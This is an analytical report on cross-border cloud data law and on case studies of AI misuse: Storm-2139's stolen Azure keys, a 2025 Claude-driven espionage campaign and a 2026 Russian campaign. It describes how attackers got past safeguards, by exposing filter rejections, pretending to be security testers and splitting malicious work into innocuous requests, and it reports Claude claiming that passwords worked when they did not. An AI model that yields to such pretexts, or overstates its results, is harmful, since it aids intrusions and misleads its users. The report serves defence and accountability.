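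US demands for data in Europe also conflict with European law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty. In 2019, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that providers would generally lack a lawful basis for sending data to the United States in response to a CLOUD Act warrant alone, except in rare cases such as a threat to someone's life. Providers therefore risk a fine of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover if they send the data, and contempt of court in the United States if they refuse, as Microsoft did in 2013. The EU and the United States opened talks on an agreement in 2019 but hadn't concluded one by June 2025.

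American officials have grounds to call the European position inconsistent, because the e-Evidence rules also apply regardless of where data is stored and can require a company to break foreign law. But the European regulation has the advantage of letting every provider object on the basis of any foreign country's law, while the CLOUD Act's procedure covers only the laws of countries that have agreements with the United States under the Act.

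### What "sovereign" clouds change

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. ActuIA reports that Microsoft's representatives told the inquiry that the company hands over data if the law compels it. This accurately describes the CLOUD Act, and any other American provider would have had to give the same answer.

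Providers sell "sovereign" clouds to customers worried about this, but the label covers arrangements with very different legal effects.

Some cloud services keep their data and staff in Europe but still belong to an American company. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, has separate German companies and European managers. This could make it harder for an employee in Seattle to look at a customer's files, and could give the German managers a stronger legal basis for resisting an American order. But a US court could still order the parent company to produce the data if it found that the parent controlled it, so legal control remains uncertain at best.

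In other arrangements, a European company owns and runs the service using American software. The French companies Orange and Capgemini do this with Microsoft's products through a joint venture called Bleu, and Thales does it with Google's technology. This can change who legally controls the data, because the American company supplies the software but doesn't hold the data. France's SecNumCloud certificate tests for this by limiting how much of the operator non-European companies may own and requiring legal and technical protection against demands from outside the EU. But a European operator with a large American business could still receive a US warrant. Operators also depend on the American supplier for updates, and a hostile government could order the supplier to stop providing them. Customer-held keys protect stored files under either arrangement, but not data that a hosted AI model has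 to read.

In June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU-wide version of these tests. According to *Carney's EU Tech Push Could Come With Major Strings Attached, Expert Warns* (Quintet, 2026), the act would set four security levels. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) suggests that Canadian companies could compete for sensitive contracts only if their data centers, data and staff were in the EU, the staff were EU citizens and the Canadian government couldn't obtain the data. These conditions address legal control as well as location.

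The US government is resisting such rules. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats in a November 2026 memo to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act by 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). Rubio argued that governments were using concerns about the act to justify policies that could disadvantage American companies. This may be partly true, since European cloud companies would profit from the restrictions, but Carniaux's answer shows that the legal concern is real.

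Cost is a more practical objection. A French Senate committee called large foreign providers a risk to data sovereignty, but it narrowed a bill on the subject partly because some local authorities would have struggled with the cost and technical work.

A truly European-controlled cloud would make abuse by the US government harder, but it wouldn't protect customers from European governments, which could still use their own laws and e-Evidence orders. It would also slow legitimate American investigations. If a criminal attacked a hospital in Ohio from a server at a purely European provider, the FBI would have to request the evidence through a treaty, which takes longer. That delay seems acceptable for public health records or defense files. It is harder to justify for anonymous short-term servers, which attackers are more likely to use.

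### Where no route leads

Most countries have no CLOUD Act agreement, and the human rights conditions rightly exclude many of them. Investigators in countries without one can still ask American providers for account records, but they usually need a treaty request for content. Salgado describes how frustration with treaties led some governments to claim powers over American companies directly, or to require them to store data locally, where local police could seize it. Excluding a country therefore protects its citizens only partly, and a dissident may be worse off if the government responds by forcing providers to keep messages on its own territory.

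Evidence is harder to get from countries that shelter attackers. Suppose the Singapore logs show that the intruder connected from a machine in Moscow, at a hosting company that serves only Russian customers. The e-Evidence rules don't cover the company because it offers no services in the EU, and a US court has no practical power over it. A treaty might not help either. Russia and the United States signed one in 1999, but a government can refuse a request on national security grounds or simply not answer, and it is unlikely to expose its own intelligence officers.

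The French investigator would then have a Russian address and a time. Intelligence agencies might match these to other attacks, or the intruder might have made a mistake with one of the earlier servers, such as paying for it with a traceable card. Otherwise, the investigator could get every rented server outside Russia shut down but would still not know who was using the machine in Moscow.

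## Stolen Azure accounts and an espionage campaign run with Claude

A customer's name and payment details identify an attacker only if the attacker opened the account. In 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used other people's credentials to reach AI models on Azure, so the account records identified the victims. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models against about 30 organizations. Microsoft and Anthropic each led the investigation into the misuse of their own service and decided what to tell the public.

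### How Storm-2139 got in

Software often identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a long random string that works like a password. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) explains that customers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and that thieves write programs to search for them. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using several customers' keys, including those of companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to make prohibited content. Microsoft couldn't establish how the group had obtained all the keys.

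Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied access, often for payment. A user typed a description of a picture into a program called de3u, which sent it to a proxy, a server that relays messages between other computers. The proxy used a stolen key to send the description to Azure through the internet company Cloudflare. It then saved the picture on a machine at an AWS address in Virginia and returned the result to the user. People made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

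The tools also helped users get past Microsoft's safeguards. They tried to stop Azure from rewriting risky prompts, and they showed when a filter had rejected a prompt, so users could learn what would get through.

### Why the account pointed to the victim

Azure customers must give their real name, location and contact details when they open an account. After that, Azure checks the key, not the person using it, so anyone who has the key looks like the customer. Since 2021, US officials have proposed requiring checks on customers. These would have given Microsoft more information about the company in Pennsylvania, but none about the thief.

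The six-person start-up's key would be especially useful to a thief, whose requests would blend in with the start-up's ordinary prompts. Microsoft might suspend the start-up while the thief switched to another key.

The account holder is still the right person to ask, because the start-up could quickly confirm that it hadn't sent 4,000 requests on a Sunday night. A provider could tell when to ask from metadata, without reading prompts. An unfamiliar network address, a jump in volume or the sudden use of an image model would all be suspicious. Microsoft found three users of the stolen access who didn't appear to have made any prohibited content, so filters looking for harmful images would have missed them.

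Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists "cover" among the benefits of stealing an AI key, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign against European political organizations for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching among them to blend in with the owners' traffic. A separate criminal group built fake identity-check pages that relayed victims' documents to the real service, then took over each session once the victim had passed the check. Stricter checks wouldn't have stopped this and might have made the stolen sessions more valuable.

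### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the suit relied on laws against hacking, bypassing copyright protection, trademark misuse and racketeering. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. The court papers stayed sealed until January 2025, when Masada announced the case for Microsoft in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*.

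Most of the suspects lived abroad, but some of what they used was in the United States. For example, the group had web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", and the organizations that manage those endings are in Virginia, where a court can give them orders.

A lawsuit also let Microsoft look for evidence beyond its own logs, which couldn't show who was using the proxy. The proxy recorded users' prompts, and the pictures were on a machine at AWS, a competitor. Subpoenaed account records from AWS or Cloudflare could have revealed who had paid for a service. In its complaint, Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for the names it found, but doesn't say which company supplied which record.

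The publicity also produced evidence. After the seizure, members speculated about one another's identities, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft had to treat these tips carefully because the senders had reasons to lie. Other people posted the lawyers' personal information online.

On 27 February 2025, seven months after discovering the thefts, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the suspect in Illinois for the same reason.

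No criminal inquiry had publicly achieved as much by then. A company can sue unknown people without persuading a prosecutor to take the case, and it has to prove only that its claims are more likely true than not. But it can't arrest anyone, and Microsoft said it was preparing to refer suspects to American and foreign police. No arrests, criminal charges or final judgment in the case seem to have become public since. The group's proxy software was on public code-sharing sites, so seizing one website couldn't prevent other people from setting up a copy.

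The speed of a civil case creates risks for people who may be innocent. Before any trial, Microsoft published a screenshot of one defendant's LinkedIn profile, along with anonymous posts discussing the person's real name. Microsoft may have had much better evidence, but someone it had wrongly identified would have had to clear their name in an American court. A judge had to approve the website seizure, but there was apparently no similar outside check on how Microsoft searched its own records before it sued.

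### Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) calls the attackers GTG-1002. They targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one in six targets if that means five.

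The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People chose the targets, and the system divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies examined networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. People approved important steps, such as starting to exploit a weakness or choosing which data to take.

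To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers pretended to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. They also kept the operation's purpose out of the individual requests, so each one looked legitimate by itself, like the four requests in the hospital example. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In its shorter post, it adds that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The company says it analysed the pace, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't show the calculation. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would make the AI's share of the time about 86% to 99%. Time is a poor measure of importance, though, because choosing a government ministry as the target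 might take a minute and matter more than hours of scanning.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes said passwords worked when they didn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them. It says it also notified the authorities, industry partners and, "as appropriate", affected organizations, but it doesn't name any of them. It had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but doesn't give the evidence for linking it to China.

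### The dispute over evidence

Security researchers soon complained that they couldn't check these claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of attackers' servers and the fingerprints of malicious files, which other organizations can search for in their own logs. Anthropic had also left out the victims' names, so outsiders couldn't ask them what had happened. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get so much more useful work out of AI models than everyone else did.

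Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. Victims may want privacy, and publishing every clue can teach attackers how to avoid detection. The attackers mostly used common, freely available tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to publish. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results also makes the report look less like an advertisement.

But server addresses, dates and a short explanation of the attribution would probably have helped defenders without exposing victims. Anthropic could also have let an independent expert inspect the evidence privately and publish a judgment. An outside check would have been useful even for simple facts. Anthropic's shorter post said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

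Tentler's doubt now looks misplaced. By September 2026, Anthropic had found lone criminals, activists and government spies running attacks in much the same way, and Microsoft had separately observed Russian hackers using AI for a large part of a campaign. There is now strong evidence that attackers can delegate most of the technical work to AI.

The attribution to China is no easier to check than it was in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 report calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds less certain than "high confidence". It also warns investigators that a sophisticated attack no longer suggests a government is responsible, since AI gives small groups similar abilities. The professional quality of the 2025 operation is therefore weak evidence of who ran it. Anthropic may have had better evidence, such as links to servers that Chinese spies had used before, but readers cannot verify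 that.

### The Russian campaign of 2026

A Russian espionage campaign is the best-documented comparable case of 2026 because at least two companies investigated it from different positions and published technical details.

On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2945, which had been interfering with hotel and conference Wi-Fi since early May. Guests who tried to get online might see a fake update that installed spyware, or instructions that tricked them into giving the attackers access to their Microsoft account. Microsoft described how the malware behaved and published the address of a server that controlled it. One program disguised itself as "Cloud Sync Service".

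Anthropic published its own account in September, calling the attackers GTG-20006. It identified more than 20 target organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. They also stole email from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When security software detected their malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until it evaded detection. Anthropic's list of the malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", which seems to match the program Microsoft had described.

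This match is useful but not fully independent, because Microsoft had thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help and Anthropic cited Microsoft's report. Still, a hotel or embassy could search its own records for the published traces, which nobody could do with the 2025 report.

The attribution is also easier to follow. Microsoft says Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group, because the two share techniques, ways of stealing email and types of victim. The American and British governments have publicly linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, the Russian intelligence service that the United States blamed for SolarWinds. Anthropic says one operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its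 Claude models* (2026).

Even with this much evidence, companies can disagree about who is responsible. CPO Magazine reports that the security firm ReliaQuest linked a similar hotel campaign to a group run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Microsoft acknowledged that the methods were similar but thought the two groups worked separately. It is therefore safer to attribute the campaign to the Russian government than to a particular agency.

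Companies can learn a lot about individuals while investigating them. In another case from the same report, Anthropic identified two Chinese-speaking operators as undergraduates in Hunan province. It knew their field of study, one student's previous internship and the security company where that student was interviewing for a job. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but the students may have mentioned some of it to Claude. Such details help with attribution, but they would reveal just as much about a student the company had wrongly suspected.

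Few of these decisions get public scrutiny. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, about 16 a week, but has published detailed case studies of only a small fraction of them.

### Who saw what

Nobody had a complete view of any of these operations. Some entries in the table are inferences from how the services work, because the companies haven't published everything they knew.

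| | Storm-2139 | 2025 espionage campaign | 2026 Russian campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI probably saw little, because Microsoft hosted and monitored the models | Anthropic saw prompts, Claude's work and the attackers' accounts | Anthropic saw the attackers building tools and running parts of the intrusions |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft saw prompts, images and the stolen keys. AWS had the account behind the Virginia address | Hosts of any rented attack servers could see account records and connections. Anthropic names none | Microsoft saw attacks on its customers' accounts and malware on Windows computers |
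| Victim | Key owners could see unexpected use and charges, but not who was responsible | Targets could see activity on their own networks, but not the instructions to Claude | Hotels could find changed Wi-Fi settings. Guests might notice only a strange update |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Whatever Microsoft referred to them, plus any findings of their own | Anthropic's information, plus any secret intelligence | Information from the companies, plus any secret intelligence |

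In 2025, Anthropic could tell a target which of its systems Claude had entered. The target could then check its own logs for the rest of the intrusion, including the addresses of any rented servers, which police could try to trace.

Prompt retention would have helped more in the espionage cases than against Storm-2139. Microsoft already kept Azure prompts for up to 30 days unless a customer had permission to turn off monitoring. Those prompts could show what people had asked for, but the key attached to each one belonged to someone other than the person who sent it.

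### When attackers change services

According to Microsoft's complaint, two of Storm-2139's providers had versions of the proxy that worked with several companies' AI services, and a third had one for Google's cloud. If Microsoft cancelled every stolen key, the group could send its users to another service. Microsoft would no longer see the prompts, and the next company would see what looked like a new problem with one of its own customers.

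The attackers in the 2025 campaign kept their overall plan in software outside Claude. That software tracked each intrusion's progress and connected Claude to other tools through an open standard that also works with other models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the attackers could in principle have continued with a different model. Anthropic also found signs that they had passed access to some victims' networks to other teams. If those teams didn't use Claude, Anthropic couldn't know what they did next.

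Criminals no longer have to build such a system themselves. Anthropic found several groups using attack frameworks that anyone can download, including PentAGI. An attacker who combines one of these frameworks with a downloadable model can run everything on a private computer, where no developer or cloud provider sees the prompts and nobody can cancel a key or suspend an account.

A cloud provider would at least have an account and a record of chip-hours for an attacker who rented chips to run the model, but not for one who used their own hardware. Even then, the victim can find traces of the intrusion and police can follow its connections, but they may never learn whether AI was involved.

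Companies could warn one another about stolen keys, which would make it harder for attackers to move between services. The 2015 information-sharing law offers some protection for sharing these warnings while it remains in force. The warnings would not prevent attackers from misusing models they have downloaded.

### Arrests and charges

No arrests, charges or sanctions specifically over the 2025 campaign or the 2026 Russian campaign seem to have been made public. This is to be expected if the attackers work for their governments, which are unlikely to hand them over. Attackers who are exposed can still lose accounts, servers and tools that took time to prepare, although AI now makes the tools quicker to replace.

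Police have had more success against criminals in countries that cooperate. In August 2026, a Canadian, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in the United States to hacking and extortion offences, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Moucka and others had taken data belonging to more than 165 organizations from the cloud company Snowflake. They used the victims' stolen logins, as Storm-2139 had.

The Canadian Press (2026) reports that the FBI had help from police in Canada, Turkey, Ukraine, Spain and Australia. Canadian officers photographed Moucka nine days before the arrest in October 2024, which came months after the thefts began. Moucka agreed to extradition the following March. The companies lost more than $9.5 million, not counting their customers' losses. The use of stolen credentials didn't prevent a conviction in this case, because investigators found other evidence and the suspect lived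 in a country willing to make the arrest.
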